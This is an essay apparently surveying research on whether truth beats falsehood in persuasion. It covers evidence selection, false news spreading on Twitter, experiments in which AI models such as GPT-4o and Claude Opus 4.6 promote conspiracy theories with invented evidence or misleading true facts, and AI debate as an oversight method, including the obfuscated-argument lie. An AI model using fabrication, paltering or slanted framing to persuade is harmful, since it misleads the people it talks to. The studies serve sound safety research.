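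The investigation does not make the judge right more often. Acquitting everybody would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts the 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, which is also 70. The prosecutor's method has a real truth advantage, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit from it.

Even that advantage depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor produced the result. Suppose the prosecutor can secretly run the test up to five times, stopping once it incriminates the person, and reports only the last result. If the results are independent, about 94% of innocent people will be incriminated, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.06. A judge who knew this would ignore the report, but one who didn't would convict about 96 people out of 100.

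Partial control of the report has a similar effect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* discusses a central bank that issues either its official assessment or, with some probability, whatever message the country's leader prefers. The firm that reads the report can't tell which it is. In one example, the official assessment is favourable three quarters of the time in good conditions and one quarter of the time in bad ones, a ratio of 3. If the leader dictated good news half the time, the ratio for favourable reports would fall to 1.4. With full control it would fall to 1, and a favourable report would be a symmetric tool.

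### Picking true evidence from a large pile

A persuader can get close to symmetry without falsifying anything. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026) with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn 45% of the balls were marked A, and in the yellow urn 10% were. The rest were marked B, C or D. A "sender" saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, then showed one or up to three of them to a "receiver", who had to estimate the chance that the urn was red. Senders could hide balls but not fake them, and they earned more the higher the estimate, whatever the urn's colour.

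The following likelihood ratios follow from the contents of the urns if the sender always shows the best balls available.

| Balls the sender can choose from | Ratio if the sender shows one A | Ratio if the sender shows three As |
|---|---|---|
| No choice: shows every ball drawn | 4.5 | 91 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 50 | 1.005 | 1.1 |

With 50 balls to choose from, a sender with a yellow urn has at least one A more than 99% of the time, so showing one proves almost nothing. Asking for three As helps a lot when the sender has few balls to choose from, but hardly at all when the sender has many. Newspapers, defence lawyers and advertisers often have a lot of evidence to choose from.

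The students mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Senders chose better balls as the pile grew, and receivers became more sceptical. But receivers' estimates were still too high in every version of the game, and their largest errors came when the sender had hidden or selected evidence. A rule requiring senders to show their full quota would have changed little, because those with many balls to choose from almost always did so already. A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", did not show their best balls when the urn was yellow. This made the messages more informative than the theory predicted, so some of the truth advantage in this experiment came from senders' reluctance to deceive.

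Other experiments point to the same weakness in listeners. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and averaged it as if nothing were missing. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found that investors made the same mistake when learning from other people's results. Listeners in the urn experiment at least knew the size of the pile, which newspaper readers do not.

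### When more reasoning leads away from the truth

The listeners discussed so far thought too little about where the evidence came from. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander raised the more uncomfortable possibility that thinking more can also lead people astray. Unlimited intelligence, evidence and time might lead everyone to the truth, but each extra bit of effort doesn't necessarily bring them closer. On some questions, which he called "epistemic traps", the easy arguments mostly favour the wrong answer and the hard ones favour the right answer. Someone who studies such a question gets worse before getting better, and may have to get further than anyone yet has before they start to improve.

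His own views on the minimum wage illustrate the pattern. At 15 he thought it obviously helped the poor, because it gave them money. At 20, after learning basic economics, he thought it obviously put them out of work. At 25 he had read studies that found no job losses and changed his mind again. At 30 he was "hopelessly confused", because he knew of a meta-analysis that covered 64 studies and found no harm, and a review that covered more than 100 and found a lot of harm. He admitted that these shifts partly reflect the order in which he happened to hear the arguments.

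One of his examples is his own hatred of telephoning people. He can't explain it, so his parents could always win the argument that he ought to do it, and his life got worse each time they won. Another is autistic patients, who often can't explain the repetitive movements known as stimming. A psychiatrist can easily argue them into agreeing that they should stop. In both cases the person had a good reason but couldn't put it into words, and debate works against anyone in that position.

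Short formats strengthen this bias. Alexander's proposal to pay senior officials a million dollars a year is an example. He cited a survey in which only 9% of Americans wanted members of Congress to earn more and 17% wanted their pay left alone, and he thought their pay stays at its present level partly because the subject seldom comes up. In his view, public debate increases the amount of argument but not the time and care that people bring to it.

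Alexander's most ambitious example is British socialism around 1900. As he tells it, the more social science educated people knew, the more likely they were to be socialists. The socialist leader Edward Pease wrote that no one seriously defended competition between rival traders any more. The good arguments against socialism, from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, came a quarter of a century later. Much of the public resisted socialism anyway, for reasons like king, country and God. Alexander thinks they were right, either by luck or because traditions that survive tend to contain some wisdom.

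The example is weaker than it looks. Alexander shifts from socialism to communism, but in the passage he quotes, Pease asks for planning, public control of industry and protection against sickness and old age. A person could want much of that without wanting a Soviet state. Alexander also chose the example with hindsight. Nobody has compared how often educated opinion was wrong and tradition right with how often the reverse was true, as it was about witchcraft. A few hand-picked cases show that $q > p$ is possible on some questions, but not whether it holds on average.

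The harder problem is that people caught in a trap can't recognise it, because the arguments for the wrong answer seem better to them. Alexander's replies are mostly practical. He wants people to find out what a tradition does before abolishing it, try changes on a small scale first, and leave unpopular ideas alone long enough to develop. He notes that the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun explained less than its rival for some time and won only because people tolerated it. He also points out that five hundred years of questioning tradition have put people on the Moon, which is strong historical evidence in favour of questioning it. Small trials are the most useful of his suggestions, because their results don't depend on which side has the easier argument.

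### The cost of refutation and the spread of false news

A falsehood may also win because it takes less effort to produce than to refute. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini said in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. If that is right, a truthful side that puts in the same effort as a dishonest one can answer only about a tenth of what the other side makes up. The result that opposed parties reveal everything does not account for this. Gentzkow and Kamenica say their model assumes that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages.

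Brandolini's remark was a quip, and there are three good replies to it. First, a refutation can be reused. If a false claim appears in a thousand places, one careful answer that takes ten times as much work as the claim takes only a hundredth as much per appearance, provided it reaches the same readers. Second, listeners can put the burden of proof on the person making the claim, so nobody has to refute an assertion that comes without evidence. Third, a critic who checks a random tenth of someone's claims can still deter lying if the penalty for being caught is more than ten times the gain from a lie. These replies depend, respectively, on a shared audience, a habit of disbelief and a reputation worth protecting, which social media mostly lack.

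The best-known evidence on this is a study of Twitter, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which followed about 126,000 chains of retweets by some 3 million people between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations had classified the stories as true or false, agreeing at least 95% of the time. False stories were about 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. According to Science News Explores' *On Twitter, fake news has greater allure than truth does*, no true story reached more than about 1,600 people, while some false ones reached tens of thousands. In a research brief, Vosoughi and colleagues report that a false story needed only about a sixth of the time a true one did to get to 1,500 people.

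Counting a retweet as a success gives a likelihood ratio of about $1/1.7$, or 0.59, so in this sample a retweet was evidence that a story was false. That figure can't be applied to news in general, because fact-checkers choose stories that somebody disputes, and a dull, accurate report that nobody questions never enters the data. To address this, Vosoughi and colleagues checked a second sample that the fact-checkers had not examined and found much the same pattern, but those stories were also rumours that had already attracted attention. People also retweet things they doubt or want to mock, so the study measured what they shared rather than what they believed.

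The original study reported that false stories on Twitter spread in deeper, more branching chains than true ones. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* and found that these differences almost disappeared when they compared chains of equal size. False stories form deeper chains because they form bigger ones, and the data fit a simple explanation: each person who sees a false story is somewhat more likely to pass it on. Even a small difference in that likelihood compounds with every retweet. If each sharer of a true story brings in 0.8 new sharers on average and each sharer of a false one brings in 0.9, the average chain has 5 people for the true story and 10 for the false one. Alexander hoped that a small advantage for the truth would compound over time, but on Twitter the compounding advantage went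 to false stories.

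## Whether AI persuades people better of true claims

Three large studies published since 2025 compare how well AI persuades people of true and false claims. On average, a model that is free to lie moves undecided people about as far towards a false claim as towards a true one. True claims have an advantage when listeners are already sure of the right answer, when the model must be accurate, or when somebody corrects the model afterwards.

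### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to promote or debunk the theory, and rated their belief again afterwards. The conversations typically lasted five minutes in the first three experiments and ten in the fourth. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so debunking nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

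The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost nothing. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Belief in the theory started at about 55. Debunking lowered it by 12.1 points and promotion raised it by 13.6. The 1.5-point advantage for falsehood could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a 1-point advantage for the truth to a 4-point advantage for falsehood. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. Debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points and promotion raised it by 11.9. The safeguards made almost no difference, as the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations that called for it.

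The average shifts were similar, but debunking produced more large ones. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far and more often produced small shifts. If success means a shift of at least 40 points, then $p = 0.16$ and $q = 0.07$, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Promotion seems to have persuaded many people that their theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give theirs up. Costello and colleagues noticed the difference in the size of shifts only after the fact, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

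Participants preferred the model that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the promoter's arguments 4.11 out of 5 and the debunker's 3.84. They also said the promoter gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they trusted AI slightly more afterwards. The standard GPT-4o received similar ratings. One sentence in the paper gives the debunker higher ratings across all four experiments combined, but this is probably an error, because it conflicts with the abstract, the discussion and the first two experiments. One likely reason for the preference is that participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the promoter agreed with them and the debunker did not. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward the promoter's behaviour.

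Lies probably worked as well as truths because people respond to claims presented as facts and can't check them during a conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature at a time from debunking conversations with an AI, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The persuasive effect survived when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, when the answers were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It shrank substantially only when the model had to persuade without evidence or factual argument.

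### Accurate claims that support a false conclusion

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence. They added a simple truth constraint, a few lines in the system prompt telling the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". Debunking still lowered belief by about 11 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.55.

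The constraint did little to reduce the debunker's persuasiveness because the debunker had made few false claims to begin with. In the second experiment, without the constraint, 4.5% of the debunker's checkable claims were false, compared with 22.8% of the promoter's. With the constraint, the figures were 4.0% and 5.9%.

Part of the decline in promotion's effect came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not try to promote the theory. In these it often began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, belief rose by nearly 8 points, 64% of promotion's earlier effect. So roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 came from the model declining to promote the theory or arguing against it, and half from weaker arguments. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would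 have argued for either side, debunking beat promotion by 3.1 points, and the margin of error only just excluded zero. They had not preregistered this experiment separately, so they describe all its results as exploratory.

The promoter's remaining effect probably depended on paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Someone who wants to suggest that NASA faked the Moon landings can truthfully say that the agency no longer has the original telemetry tapes of the first Moon walk, that the flag seems to flutter in the film, and that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. The speaker leaves out the rock samples that laboratories around the world have studied and the reflectors on the Moon that still return laser beams from Earth.

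Bayes' rule shows how far such a selection can mislead. Suppose that 20 independent facts bear on a theory. Five are twice as likely to exist if the theory is true, and 15 are twice as likely to exist if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all 20 should end at

$$2^{5} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} = \frac{1}{1024},$$

which is a probability of about 0.1%. Someone who hears only the five favourable facts, and takes them for the whole of the evidence, ends at odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. Every statement was accurate, and checking them one by one would not have helped.

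A truth constraint therefore stops the false side from making up evidence but still lets it select evidence. This helps the truth to the extent that the false side runs short of facts that seem to support it. A language model often won't run short, since it has far more facts to choose from than the senders in the urn experiment had balls. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

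*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of AI deception, separates fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", which covers true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. Models do some of this without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against it. The models summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wanted more students. With a goal, they still included about 99% of the facts on both sides, so a check for accuracy and completeness alone would have passed nearly all of these summaries. But the share of pairs in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about ten percentage points, and the wording of all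 12 models shifted towards the goal. Describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", for example, makes the same figure seem smaller. Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether the summaries changed readers' decisions, so the size of the practical effect is unclear.

### Four frontier models

In their fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues again allowed the models to invent evidence. They compared four of the most advanced models then available, all with their normal safeguards.

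| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 4% |

When debunking the theories, Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively. Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting the theories than at debunking them, while Gemini was better at debunking them. Of the three, Claude raised belief the most when promoting the theories, with the smallest share of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model can clearly persuade people of something false without most of its claims being false.

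GPT-5.2, by contrast, openly refused in 15.6% of the conversations where it was told to promote a conspiracy theory, and in 62.5% it argued against the theory instead. As a result, it lowered belief in the theory whether it was told to argue for it or against it. This makes GPT-5.2 an asymmetric tool for someone who wants to spread conspiracy theories. The asymmetry comes from the model's behaviour, since listeners were no better at resisting false arguments when GPT-5.2 made them.

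Such an advantage is only as good as the model's judgement. GPT-5.2 favours claims it judges to be accurate, and on these topics its judgement nearly always matched the fact-checker's verdict. If the accepted account of an event were wrong, the same behaviour would make the error harder to correct. The experiment can't measure how often that happens, because hardly any of the theories were true.

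### Corrections and sharing

Everyone who had talked to a promoter received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information. A second model, given the whole conversation and the first model's instructions, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour, reached 99% after talking to GPT-4o, and finished at 10% after the correction.

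In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunker got the same kind of correction, and their belief stayed down. So correcting false claims eliminated the effect of promotion but not the effect of debunking, which did not depend on them. This is good evidence that honest correction favours the truth, though the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The correction came within minutes, from a model with access to exactly what the first one had said, to people who had just learned that the first model might have deceived them.

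The gap between debunking and promotion was larger for sharing than for belief. Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Where the models followed their instructions, debunking changed what people would post roughly three times as much as promotion did. The gap was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved in the AI's direction.

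Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That fits the earlier point that a penalty for exposure favours the truth, but it is harder to reconcile with the Twitter data, in which false stories spread further. The difference may arise because a retweet takes one click, while these participants had to write a post in their own words and imagine publishing it. A small group of eager sharers could also spread a lot of false news while most people hold back.

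### Questions with known answers

The people in these experiments had little to check a conspiracy theory against. Listeners have a better chance of catching a false argument when the question has a known answer. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It falls, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test answered correctly. Participants gave their answers and their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which had to argue for an assigned answer and was free to lie. On the fifth question, the main test, it always argued against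 the participant's answer.

In the first experiment, the advisor argued about a question on which the participant had little confidence. It persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The likelihood ratio is 0.93, but with only 120 conversations the difference may well be due to chance. Jones and colleagues had predicted a truth advantage but found no sign of one on this question or in their second experiment.

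The first question in each session gave a different result. Participants had been very confident about it, and the advisor had no track record yet. Across the first two experiments, the advisor succeeded 84% of the time with right answers and 57% with wrong ones. The third experiment compared conversations with hints, each a single message stating an answer without reasons. Among people who never learned the correct answers, conversations on the first four questions succeeded 81% of the time for right answers and 48% for wrong ones. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. So the right answers were more convincing only when someone had to defend them. The evidence is somewhat inconsistent, because on the first question of that experiment the gap in conversations was only 65% to 59%.

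The fourth experiment added human advisors and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Participants now usually felt sure about the final question. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, a ratio of about 2. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.2. GPT-5's gap between right and wrong answers fell just short of statistical significance, and with so few participants, the difference between the human and AI gaps could also be due to chance.

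Jones and colleagues combined the first and last questions from all four experiments to get a clearer answer. This gave them 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. This truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase came from participants who were right, who became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose. Those who were wrong became only slightly harder to persuade. The protection is limited, because participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

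It is uncertain how much of the advantage comes from the truth itself, partly because GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned position, almost always when that position was false. In one question, it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. It conceded in 54% of those conversations. Without the conversations in which a model conceded, the overall truth advantage was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, although the link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because Jones and colleagues had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

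The other difficulty is that the right answer was also the one the model would have given on its own. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models debating before a judge are more persuasive when they defend a position they already hold. If that is the explanation here, the advantage would disappear on any question the model gets wrong. There is some evidence against this explanation from human advisors, who argued for right answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

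### What listeners learn about the advisor

A listener who can't judge an argument may still learn whom to trust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, an advisor that had been right all four times before persuaded participants 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong all four times. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the two advisors persuaded them 90% and 89% of the time. The third experiment confirmed the pattern with random assignment, on questions participants were confident about. With feedback, the reliable advisor persuaded participants 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

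Feedback can therefore give the truth an advantage that the arguments alone don't. Participants also trusted the AI a lot at the start, and bad results reduced that trust while good results hardly increased it. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded participants 83% of the time on the first question, before they knew its record. Without feedback, people who had rejected several of its false claims still trusted it on the next question. Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them.

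The third study's results partly differ. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid to persuade them argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. With each question, Claude's success rate with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while its success rate with right answers stayed roughly level. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before they had held firmly to a right answer against its arguments, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Some of that drop could be because sceptical people are more likely to hold firm in the first place, but there was no such drop with human persuaders. Quiz-takers with money at stake may have drawn conclusions about the persuader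 that unpaid students did not.

Liu and colleagues also show that the size of the apparent truth advantage depends on how it is counted. The last two rows below are estimates from their figures, assuming that persuasion moved nobody in the opposite direction.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when arguing for the right answer | 89% | 92% | 85% |
| Success when arguing for the wrong answer | 46% | 35% | 35% |
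| Change in accuracy, right answer | +12.2 points | +8.3 points | +7.8 points |
| Change in accuracy, wrong answer | −15.1 points | −17.5 points | −7.8 points |
| Share of people converted to the right answer | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Share of people converted to the wrong answer | 22% | 23% | 11% |

People who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time, so much of the apparent truth advantage in the first two rows comes from what they already knew. It also means that a persuader has more than twice as many people to mislead as to correct, which is why Claude and DeepSeek appear to do more harm than good in the middle rows. The last two rows adjust for this by dividing each change by the number of people available to convert, and they are the closest match to what Jones and colleagues measured. They show a truth advantage of nearly two to one for Claude, about 1.5 to one for DeepSeek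 and somewhat more than two to one for humans. DeepSeek's figures come from a second experiment with partly different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

### Why the results differ

Prior confidence explains much of why promotion and debunking had equal effects in the conspiracy experiments. On the scale Jones and colleagues used, where 0 means a pure guess, the average participant in those experiments would have started at about 10 and nobody would have started above 50. Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage in this range, so their results would predict equal effects. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people to compare the two directions fairly, and their results may not apply to committed believers or sceptics.

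The topic probably matters too, because people know more about some topics than others. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues got 49% of the questions right on their own, no better than guessing. Several of the questions were puzzles in which the obvious argument leads to the wrong answer, much like Alexander's "epistemic traps". Liu and colleagues used trivia, visual illusions and forecasts, on which people did much better than chance. Someone who half remembers the right answer can check a false argument against it. But the studies also differed in whether participants earned money for being right, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the results. Knowledge of a field may help less than willingness to think. Jones and colleagues found that people who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, while people who liked effortful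 thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

Jones and colleagues always allowed their models to lie, so permission to lie can't explain why they found an advantage on some questions and not on others. It does affect how models argue. Models defending a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations, and persuaders of either kind hardly ever misled people with true statements alone (51 conversations out of 3,563). Models seem to resort to this second tactic, called paltering, when they may not lie. A truth constraint should therefore help most on questions like the sourdough puzzle, where almost nothing true supports the wrong answer, and least on subjects such as the Kennedy assassination, which offer thousands of odd but accurate details. Nobody has yet tested the same constraint on both kinds of question.

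None of the three studies let an opponent answer while the persuader was talking. The simple model of two-sided persuasion, in which a listener decides only if exactly one side convinces them, gives a rough idea of the effect an opponent might have. With the combined success rates of 81% and 71%, the true side would win about 64% of the listeners who decide, though only 37% would decide at all. With the human advisors' rates of 65% and 33%, it would win 79%. The true side should do better than these estimates if it can point out facts the other side invented. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments support this, but the honest side always spoke last in those experiments.

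## AI debate as a method meant to favour truth

AI debate gives the persuader an opponent, which none of the three persuasion studies did. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the model that convinces the judge earns the reward. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method for training models on tasks too complicated for a person to assess unaided. They hoped telling the truth would be the easiest way to win, which would make debate an asymmetric weapon even if persuasion on its own is not.

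### The procedure and its premise

A debate has five steps:

1. Both models see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Training adjusts both models to win more often, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss.

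After training, a model can stop at the second step and answer without a debate, because the training debates have already shaped its answers. The proposal is therefore a training method, although most experiments have staged debates between models that were already trained.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, a judge asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion flips with each statement, so stopping early could easily produce the wrong verdict. The debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Bali's beaches and the case for Hawaii never come up, because each model tries to win with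 a single line of argument. The resulting exchange stands in for a huge tree of possible arguments, much as one game of Go between two professionals gives an amateur a fair idea of who is stronger.

The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. The premise is nearly the reverse of Brandolini's remark about refuting nonsense, but both could be true, since he was talking about public argument. In an AI debate, by contrast, the judge has to read the reply, and the reply needs to expose only one flaw.

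### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 128. The right answer is 31, but Alice says 32. The judge can add and can test whether one small number is prime, but won't test all 128. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for such questions in which Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice's two counts must add up to 32, so at least one is false.

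| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | 32 | 31 | 18 and 14 | 64–127 |
| 64–127 | 14 | 13 | 7 and 7 | 64–95 |
| 64–95 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 80–95 |
| 80–95 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 88–95 |
| 88–95 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 88–91 |
| 88–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 90–91 |
| 90–91 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 91 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, so Alice loses. The judge has done seven additions and checked whether one number is prime. Doubling the range adds one round, so about 40 rounds would be enough for a trillion numbers. If Alice had said 31 and counted honestly throughout, every half Bob could pick would have led to a true statement. With competent debaters, then, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$.

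Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to make the general point. Let $H$ be a check the judge can do quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can settle a question $q$ if $H(q)$ gives the answer. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions that have a checkable proof $x$:

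$$\exists x\; H(q, x).$$

An opponent extends this to questions of the form

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y),$$

which says that Alice has a claim $x$ that survives every reply $y$ Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle anything in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns belongs to this class.

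The proof assumes that both models play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes in the last check. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to reach that limit. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. It matters that the debaters could choose pixels but not invent them. Irving and colleagues point out that two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

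### When the judge runs out of time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked when the best strategy in a debate leads to the true answer. In their "feature debates", the world consists of separate facts. Both debaters know all the facts and reveal one per turn. The judge can verify facts and updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, but hears only $N$ facts from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

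Kovařík and Carey proved that the true answer wins if it depends on at most $N$ facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. If the debate is shorter than that, the winning answer can be far from the truth. Imagine a machine that runs only if all ten of its parts work, and suppose each part works with probability 90%, independently of the rest. Each debater can reveal four facts. If one part is broken, a debater shows it and the judge knows that the machine won't run. If all ten work, one debater shows four good parts while the other uses up turns on the colour of the paint. Six parts remain unknown, so the judge ends up with a belief of

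$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

that the machine runs. Both debaters know that it does, but the answer that wins is "53%".

This debate would expose a false claim that the machine runs, but it can't establish a true one, because presenting a counterexample takes one turn and proving that none exists takes ten. The prime-counting debate avoided this problem because Alice could summarise half the numbers in one statement and Bob could say which summary was wrong. Feature debates don't allow summaries, so they share the weakness of disclosure by opposed parties, which also needs a judge with time to hear everything.

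### A flaw that neither side can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate in which Bob no longer knows which part of the range to dispute. Alice claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both models know from a quick test that the number has factors, but nobody has published a fast way to find them, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on that. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into four ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Three of these statements are true and one is false, but neither model can tell which one is false.

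If Bob picks a range at random, he has a one in four chance of choosing the one with the error. Alice then splits that range into four, and Bob has to guess again. After ten rounds, the chance that he has picked correctly every time is about one in a million. Alice therefore wins almost every time, even though both models can identify her claim as false. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. In such cases, a debater can easily tell a lie that is very hard to refute by pointing to the mistake.

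The solution that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, prover-estimator debate, lets Bob express doubt without locating the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the claim at issue.
2. Alice breaks the claim down into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and so for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high.
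5. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until they reach something a person can check.

If Bob gave the last subclaim a probability $b$, Alice's payoff for it is

$$a\,(v - b),$$

where $a$ is $+1$ if she called Bob's number too low and $-1$ if she called it too high, and $v$ is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. Earlier rounds use a similar formula, which compares Bob's estimates from one round with those from the next.

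Bob can now deal with the enormous number. He gives each of the four ranges a 75% chance of containing no factor and adds that exactly one of the four statements is false, which fits his certainty that the number isn't prime. Alice has to say where he is wrong. Suppose she picks a range and calls his 75% too low. She can't locate the factor either, so she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time:

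$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.$$

On average, hiding the flaw gains her nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that needs only moderately more computation than hers and leaves her almost no reward for wrong answers. An honest Alice can be sure of a positive payoff if she can correctly answer every subclaim in her own argument and the argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong.

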